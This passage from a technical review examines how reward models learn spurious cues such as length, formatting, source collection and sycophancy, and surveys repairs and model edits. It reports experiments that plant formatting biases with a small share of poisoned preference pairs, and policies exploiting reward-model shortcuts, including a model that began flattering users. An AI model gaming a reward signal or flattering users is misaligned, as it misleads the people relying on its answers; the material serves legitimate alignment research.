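Random borrowing may even encourage a reward model to recognise collections. In Preference 700K, which Liu, Xiong and colleagues used, roughly three-quarters of the borrowed responses would come from a different collection than the prompt, judging by the collections' sizes. A model could pick the right response by matching a Reddit-style answer to a Reddit-style prompt. Borrowing only within a collection should avoid this. It would also balance each cue within each collection, which matters when a cue helps in one collection and hurts in another.

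### What the planted cues showed

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested the method by adding a known artifact to the training data. They put each chosen response entirely in bold with probability 0.1, then added an emoji to the end of each chosen response with probability 0.1. They trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data.

The test used 8 or 64 new responses to each prompt, with the emoji added at random to between 5% and 50% of them, and each reward model picked the best response. If 5% of responses have the emoji, a model that ignores it should pick one of those about 5% of the time. At the same rate, a model that always prefers the emoji would pick one whenever at least one response had it, which is 34% of the time with 8 responses and 96% with 64. The emoji affected the RRM's choices less than the ordinary model's. An experiment with the planted opening "Sure, here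 is the response:" gave the same result.

The emoji test used responses that answered the prompt, so it is some evidence that the RRM hadn't learned to use the cue among relevant responses. But the emoji was the only cue the researchers added at test time, so the test gives little evidence about bold text.

They also compared the models without planted cues, using best-of-n on the AlpacaEval prompts. A language model judged the selected responses against GPT-4's.

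| Responses per prompt | Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ordinary | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| 8 | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| 64 | Ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| 64 | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

The RRM chose much shorter responses that still won slightly more often. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. With a smaller 2-billion-parameter base model, the overall gain was only 1.2 points, and accuracy on reasoning again fell. Without the ties, the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained with DPO fell only from 52.5% to 51.7%.

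The method can also create harmful labels. An unsafe response may be labeled as chosen because it is on topic, or tie with a safe response because both are off topic. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest filtering out these pairs with a separate safety model.

### Adding ties that answer the prompt

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, use a different kind of tie, in which both responses answer the prompt equally well but differ in the suspect cue. A coin flip decides which one to label as chosen. RRM leaves a model free to use the cue when choosing between relevant responses, but training on these ties penalizes that.

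If the model scores the two tied responses equally, its loss is 0.69 whichever one the coin flip labels the winner. If the cue adds 2 points to one response's score, the loss is 0.13 when that response wins and 2.13 when it loses, an average of 1.13. Training on ties therefore pushes the cue's weight towards zero, while the model can still learn real differences in quality from the other pairs.

More data of the original kind wouldn't have this effect, because the cue would go with the chosen response just as often. In a simplified linear model, ties shrink the weight to at most this fraction of its original size:

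α / (α + (1 − α)k)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs, and k is how many times larger the squared differences in the cue are in ties than in ordinary pairs. If a quarter of the data are ties and k is 5, the fraction is 0.75/(0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5%. Ties in which the cue differs strongly therefore reduce the weight most, but never to zero.

To test this on a language model, the researchers invented hotels whose value depended on price, distance and rating. Other details, such as lobby size, correlated with value in the training data but didn't affect it. Ordinary DPO picked the better hotel 92.3% of the time on data with similar correlations and 64.2% of the time on data with those correlations reversed. DPO with ties did so 92.4% and 86.7% of the time.

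In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out that methods like RRM keep many added pairs even after filtering. RRM expanded its training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They asked whether a few well-chosen ties could provide most of the benefit.

Their less resource-intensive method trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures the gap between its scores for the two responses in each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps. If the model already scores both responses equally, training on the tie corrects nothing.

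They tested this on another version of the hotel task and on pairs where the safe response is always right. In the second task, they added emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. To make a tie, they removed the emojis from a copy of the safe response. The table shows the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the reversed tests after training with 500 ties.

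| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant. With real responses, a large score gap in a supposed tie might mean that one response really is better. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps could then select those most wrongly treated as ties, so someone should check the chosen pairs by hand.

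The original tie method has a related limit, which its developers acknowledge in a discussion of their forum post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*. Ties can use a more careful judgment to correct a hasty one, but they can't correct errors in the careful judgment.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made translation and summarisation worse. Two versions of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this decline.

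### Learning how much each pair should count

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, keep the original pairs and use a small set of trusted comparisons to learn a weight for each one. Every weight starts at 1. They train a reward model, measure its loss on the trusted set, and calculate how that loss would change if each training pair had counted slightly more. They reduce a pair's weight if counting it more would raise the loss, and increase it if that would lower the loss. Then they train further and repeat these steps.

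In one test, the training data was 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena users, and the trusted set was 6,796 comparisons about science, maths and coding. The trusted labels came from qualified people or automatic checks against known answers. On another 6,796 such comparisons, weighting the votes lowered the loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted votes had taught the model little about judging technical answers.

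The weights also helped when labels came from different sources. Adding 110,000 labels from a Gemini model to 45,000 human votes made the trained model worse without the weights, but with them the mixture gave the best results. The weights also recovered most of the performance lost when the researchers added votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

Learning weights for the pairs requires repeated training, but Driss and colleagues found that they could learn them on a model with half a billion parameters and reuse them for models of up to 7 billion. They also trained a simple formula to predict a pair's weight from its text, so a developer can weight new pairs without repeating the training.

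The trusted set can be a ranking of chatbots instead of preference pairs. In another experiment, weights were chosen so that the reward model's average scores would rank chatbots as the Arena does. Relabelling in CHARM has a similar aim. Across nine tests on chatbots left out of the process, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

None of this directly tests whether weighting removes a source shortcut. The technical results may improve simply because technical pairs gain weight. If longer answers also win too often in the trusted set, the weights may strengthen a length bias. Weighting also can't supply missing counterexamples. If a generator wins 90% of its pairs, giving its losses nine times the weight would balance its wins and losses, but a generator that wins every pair has no losses to reweight.

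### When a repair creates a new shortcut

Cues often occur together, so removing one can make a reward model rely more on another. Suppose longer responses also tend to have more bullet points, and neither cue reflects quality. In the linear approximation that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues use, with both cues on the same scale, the weights are proportional to:

length weight = (a − ρb)/(1 − ρ²)

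bullet weight = (b − ρa)/(1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are how much more of each cue the chosen responses have, on average, than the rejected ones, and ρ measures how strongly the differences in the two cues are correlated. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and a developer balances length and changes nothing else.

| Data | a | b | Length weight | Bullet weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
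| After balancing length | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The bonus for bullet points has doubled, and the bonus for length has become a penalty of the same size. Balancing both cues together would have brought both weights to zero.

The same thing can happen when the other feature is real quality. If longer answers win more often because they are more thorough, forcing them to win half the time teaches the model to penalise length among equally thorough answers. Some newer reward models do penalise length. The RRM data may carry some of this risk, since its chosen responses ended up shorter on average than the rejected ones. A safer target is that length doesn't predict the winner when two responses are equally good, even if longer responses still win more often overall.

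Fixing one cue may also achieve very little. Wang and colleagues tried three separate repairs on one of their mixed-generator datasets. The share of harmful replies went from 51% to 49% when they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, to 60% when they removed formatting marks, and to 53% when they matched how relevant the responses were. None of the repairs clearly helped, though with 100 test requests, even the rise to 60% could be chance.

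Data selection can create a length bias too. Driss and colleagues compared their weights with methods that score each pair's usefulness and keep only the highest-scoring pairs. When these methods kept a small share of the data, the remaining pairs increasingly favoured longer responses. After any repair, the developer should therefore rerun the partial-input baselines on every cue, including those that looked harmless before.

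### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on what the audit found and whether the developer can still collect data.

| Finding | Repair to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One generator usually wins, and the developer can collect new pairs | Draw both responses from one generator | The judge can't tell the responses apart |
| One generator usually wins in existing pairs | Balance its wins and losses | Many of the rarer results are labelling errors |
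| One generator always wins | Find equally good pairs, then swap their labels or treat them as ties | The judge misses real differences in quality |
| A known cue predicts the winner, perhaps in opposite directions in different collections | Add ties that vary the cue, using prompts from every collection | A correlated cue takes its place |
| Responses alone predict the winner, but the cue is unknown | Borrow responses from other prompts in the same collection | Unsafe responses become chosen ones |
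| Some collections are noisy or conflict with the intended use | Learn weights from a trusted set | The trusted set has artifacts of its own |
| Prompts reveal the rater group | Assign prompts to raters at random | Raters judge topics they don't know |

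## Training or editing the reward model to ignore the source

Developers can't always repair the comparisons, because they may have only a finished reward model or too many comparisons to relabel. Several methods change the model instead. An engineer would probably start by editing a finished model, because that needs no retraining. The next option is to change how much each pair counts during training, and the last is to add new terms to the training loss. The easier methods address cues such as length, and the one that addresses the source directly takes the most work.

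### Deleting a direction from a finished model

Deleting a direction from the activations, which can test whether a reward model uses information about the source, can also repair the model. Fein and colleagues use this technique, called null-space projection, to remove a cue at the last layer, where the score is w · h. For length, they run short and long versions of the same correct answers through the reward model. They subtract the average activations of the short versions from those of the long ones and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction, the edited activations are:

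h′ = h − (p · h)p

The edited score, w · h′, equals (w − (w · p)p) · h, so an engineer can make the edit once in the last layer's weights and then use the model as before.

In an invented example, a reward model has two activations, one that tracks length and one that tracks correctness, with weights (1, 1). A short correct answer has activations (1, 2) and scores 3, while a long wrong answer has activations (3, 1) and scores 4. Deleting the length direction, (1, 0), changes the activations to (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the correct answer now scores higher, 2 to 1.

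The edit works only if the direction contains little besides the cue. Suppose the long examples were also correct more often than the short ones, and the estimated direction was (0.6, 0.8). Deleting it changes the weights to (0.16, −0.12). The wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.36 against −0.08 for the correct one, and the model now slightly penalises correctness.

### Newer reward models had overcorrected for length

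To test the method on length, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model answer grade-school maths questions. For each question, they kept one correct and one incorrect answer, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, and had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A long-winded correct answer may be worse than a brief one, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher.

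| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Short, after | Long correct answer, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

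The older DeBERTa model mostly chose the longer answer. With the length direction removed, it does no better than guessing, so the edit removed the bias but didn't make the model able to judge maths.

The four newer models have the opposite fault. Their accuracy averages 80% when the correct answer is short and 66% when it is long. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them favouring long answers, and Fein and colleagues think such curation can overcorrect. Deleting the length direction raised average accuracy to 76% when the correct answer is long and left it at 80% when it is short.

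The edit also helped with best-of-n selection. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate of the selected responses rose for four of the five reward models. On maths questions, the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The AlpacaEval result required a new direction, estimated from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts, so a direction found on maths may not suit open-ended chat.

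The edit worked even better on hedging than on length. Before the edit, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Afterward, no model's accuracy fell by more than 1.8 points.

Deleting the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa (2.2 points) and the Allen Institute model (1.9) dropped the most. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the drop was under five points, which is a generous limit, since about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard.

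### What a single direction can't remove

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues chose questions that a reward model could judge correctly, then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still preferred the response that agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement couldn't fix this without causing other problems, such as making the models reject correct suggestions. A response that agrees with a correct suggestion looks much like one that agrees with a wrong suggestion, except for the answer itself.

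They argue that a single global edit can't remove a preference for a language model's style either, because the preference can have several causes that vary with the prompt. If so, a generator shortcut would also be hard to remove, since a reward model can recognise a generator mainly by its style.

A length rule that reverses between collections could also remain after the edit, because by the last layer the model may have combined collection and length into one feature, "has the length that wins in this collection". Across the whole pool, long and short answers have this feature equally often, so subtracting the average for short answers from the average for long ones wouldn't reveal it. The engineer would have to estimate the direction within one collection at a time, which requires knowing which collection each pair came from.

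### Choosing the edits for each dataset

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, choose edits from a menu of seven cues: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They change only the weights of the last layer:

w′ = w − λ × [(w · c)/(c · c)] × c

Here c is the direction for a cue and λ is the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the edit is the same deletion as before. In the example with weights (1, 1) and length direction (1, 0), a strength of 0.5 gives weights of (0.5, 1), which halves the bonus for length. A strength of 1.5 gives (−0.5, 1), which turns the bonus into a penalty.

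To find the directions, they train a small sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations for Skywork 80K. They match each cue to one of the autoencoder's features, using measurements such as word counts and, for most cues, rewrites that add or remove the cue. The direction c is the one along which the activations vary with that feature. For each cue, they choose the strength that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by at most two points.

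Given a new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the cues by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits. Choosing the edits doesn't require knowing which responses people preferred, and 100 examples usually led to the same choice as the full set.

The table compares the average accuracy of five reward models. RRM-style fine-tuning, which uses responses from other prompts, is the stronger of the two training methods tested.

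| Test set | Original | RRM-style fine-tuning | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Arena-StyleConflict is a new test set of 1,000 real votes. In every pair, the user preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The original models got only a third of these right, so they rely too heavily on length and formatting when users prefer the shorter response.

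The test set can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. The hard pairs in RM-Bench are also one-sided because the better response always has the plainer style. BiasReducer may have overcorrected. For a reward model based on Mistral, a single edit with a strength of 1 raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 21.5 points, while the strength BiasReducer chose raised it by 31.4. The larger gain suggests that the edit did more than remove the preference for the cue and started to penalise it. A matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer response would show how much that penalty reduced accuracy.

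The experiments also show that finding a feature for a cue isn't enough to remove the cue's influence. When Liu, Miao and colleagues edited along the direction the autoencoder uses to represent a cue, accuracy rose by about half a point on each test set, compared with 6 to 16 points when they edited along the direction in which the activations vary with the cue. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* also uses sparse autoencoders without retraining, but it suppresses features that become unusually active when someone rewords a response or adds a misleading phrase.

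In that 2026 paper, sparse features separated altered responses from unaltered ones much better than raw activations did, so they may be a better place to look for cues that ordinary projection misses.

### Giving fragile pairs less weight

If editing isn't enough, the engineer can retrain on the same pairs but count some of them less. An overlapping team, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. Before training, they use simple rules to make copies of each chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or a more neutral tone. During training, they check how much the gap between the chosen and rejected scores changes when a copy replaces the original:

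sensitivity = average change in the gap + μ × share of copies that score below the rejected response

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Suppose a chosen response scores 2.0, the rejected one 1.5 and the plainer copy 1.3. The gap goes from 0.5 to −0.2, a change of 0.7. If μ is 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the pair keeps 10% of its weight. If the copy had scored 1.9, the sensitivity would be 0.1 and the pair would keep 90%. The copies only set the weights, and the model never trains on them as new comparisons.

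The team trained two Qwen3 models on a single preference collection, HelpSteer3, and tested them on RM-Bench. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on easy pairs, where the better response has the more elaborate style, stayed at about 91% and 90%, respectively. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank but remained large, so both models still rely heavily on style. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one only 0.1.

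The weights need to be recalculated as the model trains. When the team calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. The model hadn't learned any shortcuts yet, so its reactions to the edits gave little indication of which pairs would later encourage shortcuts. Recalculating more often gave steadily better results.

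The formula counts a copy as a reversal whenever it scores below the rejected response, even if the original chosen response did too. This weakness could matter for source shortcuts. Suppose a model favours long answers and wrongly ranks a short chosen answer below a long rejected one. Editing the short answer's formatting may change nothing, but the pair still loses weight because the copy also ranks below the rejected one. The pair should count for more, because it is a counterexample to the shortcut. How much this matters depends on μ.

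To use the method on generators, the engineer would need edits that hide which chatbot wrote a response. Paraphrasing probably won't be enough, since a classifier can still identify the chatbot after its response is paraphrased.

### Penalising the link between cue and score

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) adds penalties for several cues at once. Its method, group-invariant training, is based on the idea that some changes to a response, such as padding it or making its tone more agreeable, should not affect its score. The name comes from mathematics, where a group is a set of changes that can be combined and undone, and a quantity is invariant if none of those changes alters it.

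Averaging over every possible change is impractical, so they measure the cues directly. Simple programs count characters and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates traits such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair becomes:

loss = −log sigmoid(score gap − λ₁K) + λ₂R

K measures how similar the two responses are on the cues. It is 1 when they match exactly and approaches 0 as they differ more. Subtracting λ₁K gives pairs more influence on training when the cues can't explain the preference. Because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, this increases a pair's influence by at most about 10%.

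R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each cue across a batch of responses. A model can lower R by ignoring the cues, but because the batch mixes prompts, it can also have a low R while still favoring a cue within each prompt. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 0 and 1, while those to another have 300 and 400 words and score −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and score is zero, even though the longer response scores higher for both prompts.

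Ye and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the pool of eight collections that Dong and colleagues assembled, without labels showing which collection each pair came from. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for Dong and colleagues' model. On RM-Bench, scores from a version built on Llama 3.1 had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy.

However, that version scored 90.6% on the easy pairs in RM-Bench and 46.9% on the hard ones. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on both, so the near-zero correlations don't show that the model stopped using style to choose between two responses. The loophole is one possible reason, and an engineer could close it by measuring the correlation between differences within pairs.

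The cues that GPT-4o rated included helpfulness, and penalising a correlation between the score and helpfulness risks removing what the reward model should measure. An engineer who used a source probe's output as a cue would run the same risk if the recognisable generators also wrote better answers.

### Making two domains indistinguishable

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) train a reward model to remove information about which of two domains a response came from. A domain can be a language, a style of writing or a collection. They designed their method, DIAL, for cases where people have labelled comparisons in only one of the domains.

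DIAL adds a second output, called the critic, beside the usual score. Training then combines two losses:

- The preference loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled pairs.
- The domain loss is the critic's average output on the labelled domain minus its average on the unlabelled one.

The critic is trained to maximize the domain loss, while the language model is trained to minimize it by changing its representations. Limiting how steeply the critic's output can change keeps the loss from growing without bound. Under this limit, the maximum loss is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of representations would have to move to match the other.

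If the training succeeds, the representations from the two domains overlap so closely that the critic can't distinguish them. A reward model that doesn't represent the domain can't apply a different rule in each one. Some domain information may remain that the critic didn't detect, so an engineer should check by training a new source probe on the finished model.

The results depended on how similar the domains were. In one experiment, the labelled data were English comparisons from Reddit, and the unlabelled data were machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL raised average accuracy on the translations from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as training on labelled translations. In another experiment, the labelled data were short fragments of student essays, and the unlabelled data were full essays. DIAL raised the rank correlation between the model's scores and people's from 0.51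 to 0.56, while training on labelled full essays gave 0.86.

### The odd-one-out test

Wu and Choudhury also built a task with an obvious shortcut. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the right answer is the odd one out. If a model trains only on questions with four fruits, it can get all of them right by picking the food that isn't a fruit.

That rule fails on a question with four vegetables. If the odd item is a dessert, nothing on the list is a fruit, so the model guesses and is right 20% of the time. If the odd item is a fruit, the model always rejects the right answer. If the odd item is equally likely to come from any of the other four categories, the expected accuracy is 15%.

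Across the 20 combinations of training and test categories, an ordinary reward model averaged 31.8%. It was within five points of chance on seven of them, and scored only 9.1% when trained on fruits and tested on snacks. It scored much higher on a few, such as 70.8% when trained on vegetables and tested on fruits, so it hadn't always learned the bare rule. DIAL averaged 55.9% and scored higher than the ordinary model on all 20.

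DIAL's training used unlabelled questions from the test category, and ordinary training did not. The improvement therefore shows what a developer can gain from unlabelled data in a known new domain, but not that the model would handle a category absent from its training data.

Wu and Choudhury describe how the method can fail. Suppose the labelled questions have four fruits and one vegetable, and the unlabelled ones have four vegetables and one fruit. The model could make the two sets of representations match while still using the rule "not a fruit". Matching the domains doesn't guarantee that good answers in one domain are matched with good answers in the other.

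They also prove that the error in the new domain is at most the error in the labelled domain plus a term that grows with the distance between the two domains. But they assume that the same true reward function applies in both. This can be false for pooled collections, for instance when one group of raters likes jokes and another doesn't.

### When invariance erases real information

Removing information about the source from a reward model's representations can also remove information about quality. Suppose 70% of a strong chatbot's responses are good, compared with 30% of a weak one's. If the representations of the two chatbots' responses have the same distribution, so do their scores, and the model must rate the same share of each chatbot's responses as good. If that share is 50%, the model misclassifies at least 20% of each chatbot's responses, and no other share gives a lower average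 error across the two.

The loss can also affect comparisons between two responses from the same policy. If the strong chatbot checks its calculations more often than the weak one, checking helps identify it. A reward model that must not reveal which chatbot wrote a response may stop representing whether the response checks its calculations, and could then no longer reward a policy for checking them.

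The two parts of HH-RLHF pose a similar problem. Hiding which part a conversation came from also hides some of the information about whether the request is harmful, and the model needs that information to score a refusal.

The engineer could limit the damage by matching chosen responses only with chosen ones, and rejected responses only with rejected ones. The strong chatbot could still have a larger share of high-scoring responses. This method requires preference labels, which pooled preference data has but some domains in Wu and Choudhury's experiments lacked. The engineer could also match only responses to similar requests, so that the model isn't trained to hide the difference between a request for a bomb and a request for a cake.

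### Comparing the methods

The gains in the table come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Needs source labels | Needs retraining | Cues handled | Measured gain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | No | No | Length, hedging, position in a list | Long correct answers, four newer models: 66% to 76% | RewardBench 2: 70.1% to 69.3% |
| BiasReducer | No | Only a small helper network | Seven cues, including length, formatting and sycophancy | Hard pairs in RM-Bench: 52.5% to 60.8% | Up to 2 points allowed on held-out pairs |
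| DynaCF | No | Yes | Formatting, padding, tone, stock phrases | Hard pairs in RM-Bench, smaller model: 41.3% to 50.0% | Easy pairs: 91.3% to 91.1% |
| Group-invariant training | No | Yes | Length, word variety, traits rated by GPT-4o | RewardBench: 84.7% to 87.8% | Ordinary chat: 99.4% to 98.7% |
| DIAL | Yes | Yes | Any difference between the two domains | Translated comparisons: 62.1% to 66.1% | One of nine translation tests fell by a point |

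Only DIAL's experiments varied the source itself. Besides the two essay collections, Wu and Choudhury trained on Reddit comments that a Gemma model had rewritten in formal English and tested on the originals, so the generator changed between training and testing. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%. But both responses in each pair had the same kind of author, so the model couldn't use the generator to tell which one people preferred. The experiments on the other four methods measured cues such as length, formatting and tone. Group-invariant training used a pool of eight collections, but Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the model's scores still depended on the collection.

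## Checking whether the policy exploits the shortcut

A shortcut in a reward model affects users only if a policy learns to exploit it. For a flaw in the comparisons to change how a chatbot writes, three things have to be true:

1. The data contain an artifact, so a cue predicts which response won because of how a team made the data.
2. The reward model relies on the artifact, so adding the cue to a response raises its score.
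3. After training against that reward model, the policy produces the cue more often than it would have with a reward model that lacked the shortcut.

The third link is the hardest to establish because training changes many things about a policy at once. A chatbot that uses more bullet points after RLHF may have learned to do so from an artifact or for some other reason.

### What a policy can exploit

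The policy controls the length, formatting and phrasing of its responses, so during training it can drift toward the style of a generator that the reward model favours. It doesn't need any information about that generator. When some of its responses happen to resemble the favoured style, they score higher, and training makes them more likely. Training can't reinforce the style if the policy never writes anything resembling it.

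The policy doesn't control the prompt, so if the reward model infers the collection from the prompt, the policy can't affect which collection's rule applies. It can still learn what each rule rewards. In the earlier pool, longer responses usually win in collection A and shorter ones in collection B. Suppose half of the policy's responses are long at the start, the favoured length is worth 0.1 points, and η, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is also 0.1. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of the favoured length by e, or about 2.7, so long responses make up 73% of the answers to prompts that resemble A and 27% of the answers to prompts that resemble B. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall share is still 50%, and an auditor who tracked only that share would see no change.

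The interpretability company Goodfire found a real change that an average had hidden. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes training models with DPO on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Tests of sycophancy showed almost no overall change. But the trained model had started to praise users who sent nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which the earlier model had answered neutrally. (Goodfire sells the software it used to find this.)

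The prompt doesn't completely prevent a policy from influencing which collection the reward model infers. A response can also contain signs of a collection, such as the informality of a Reddit comment, and the policy can learn to produce those.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of the whole chain. They planted the artifact themselves, so they knew the first link held.

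They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clear differences in quality ratings and removed those that contained the cue they wanted to study. To make biased pairs, they collected responses that used bold text or lists, removed the formatting from a copy of each, and labelled the formatted version as chosen. They mixed a few of these pairs into the clean data and trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind. The two columns show different models, except for the clean baseline, which is the same in both.

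| Share of biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. So few pairs are enough partly because the two responses in each pair differ only in formatting, which leaves the reward model nothing else to learn from them. The clean data also contained no counterexamples. A natural artifact occurs alongside real differences in quality, so it would probably need many more pairs to have the same effect.

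Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to select responses and to train policies. When a reward model biased towards both cues picked the best of 256 responses, the share with bold text was 51.9%, up from 42.8% for a single response, and the share with lists was 64.4%, up from 57.1%. Selecting with the clean reward model also raised both shares, but usually by less than selecting with the biased ones. The pattern was similar after a round of DPO on the policy's own responses, labelled by each reward model.

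These are the best comparisons in the paper for the third link, because the reward models had the same base model and differed only in the planted biased pairs. Those pairs made up 1.4% to 2.1% of the data here, more than the "less than 1%" in the paper's summary. Two other runs had less than 1% biased pairs but no clean reward model for comparison.

### Larger changes without a clean comparison

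The changes were much larger when training began from a policy that hardly ever used bold text. Zhang and colleagues trained this policy separately with one round of DPO, with three rounds of DPO that each used fresh responses, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All three methods used a reward model with planted preferences for both cues. The table also includes two policies that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models without planted pairs.

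| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Length-adjusted win rate | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| One round of DPO, planted | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO, planted | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO, planted | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Dong and colleagues' repeated DPO, not planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
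| OpenRLHF's PPO, not planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

The last two rows make it much less clear that the policies exploited the planted bias, though the first four would otherwise look like strong evidence that they did. Dong and colleagues' policy used more bold text than any policy with the planted bias, and OpenRLHF's used the most lists. These two policies aren't clean controls, because their reward models had trained on more data, including UltraFeedback. But they show that a policy can start using a lot of bold text without anyone planting a preference for it.

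The win rates don't show whether the responses improved either. GPT-4 judged the responses, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred a response with bold text to an otherwise identical one 89.5% of the time. Scores on maths and coding problems, which have known answers, changed by only a few points. The experiment didn't include human ratings of the trained policies.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger effect of repeated training to exploration, since the policy keeps finding new responses that the reward model overrates. Another, simpler reason is that they reset the reference model after each round, so the penalty applied only to the distance moved in that round. In the ideal solution, a bonus of 0.15 with η at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a cue by 4.5 in one round and by 90 in three. A cue that started in 0.37% of responses would appear in 1.6% after one round and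 25% after three. Two policies can therefore differ in how often they use a cue just because one has moved further from its starting point.

### The same cues in an ordinary pool

Zhang and colleagues also measured the cues in Preference 700K, the pool that Dong and colleagues assembled, and in FsfairX, a reward model trained on that pool.

| Cue | Chosen responses with the cue | Rejected responses with the cue | FsfairX preferred the cue |
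|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrases, such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

For all six cues, the reward model's preference goes in the same direction as the difference in the data. If the directions were unrelated and the cues independent, this would happen by chance 1 time in 64. As in other tests on near-identical responses, the percentages are a poor measure of how large each bonus is.

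Bold text could be an example of the whole chain in ordinary data. Chosen responses used it slightly more often, the reward model nearly always preferred it, and Dong and colleagues' policy went from using it in 0.4% of responses to using it in 41.5%. But nobody trained a matching reward model on data in which bold text didn't predict the winner. The counts also cover the whole pool, so we can't tell from them whether bold text predicts the winner because a few strong chatbots use it, because the raters like it, or both.

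### Length in trained policies

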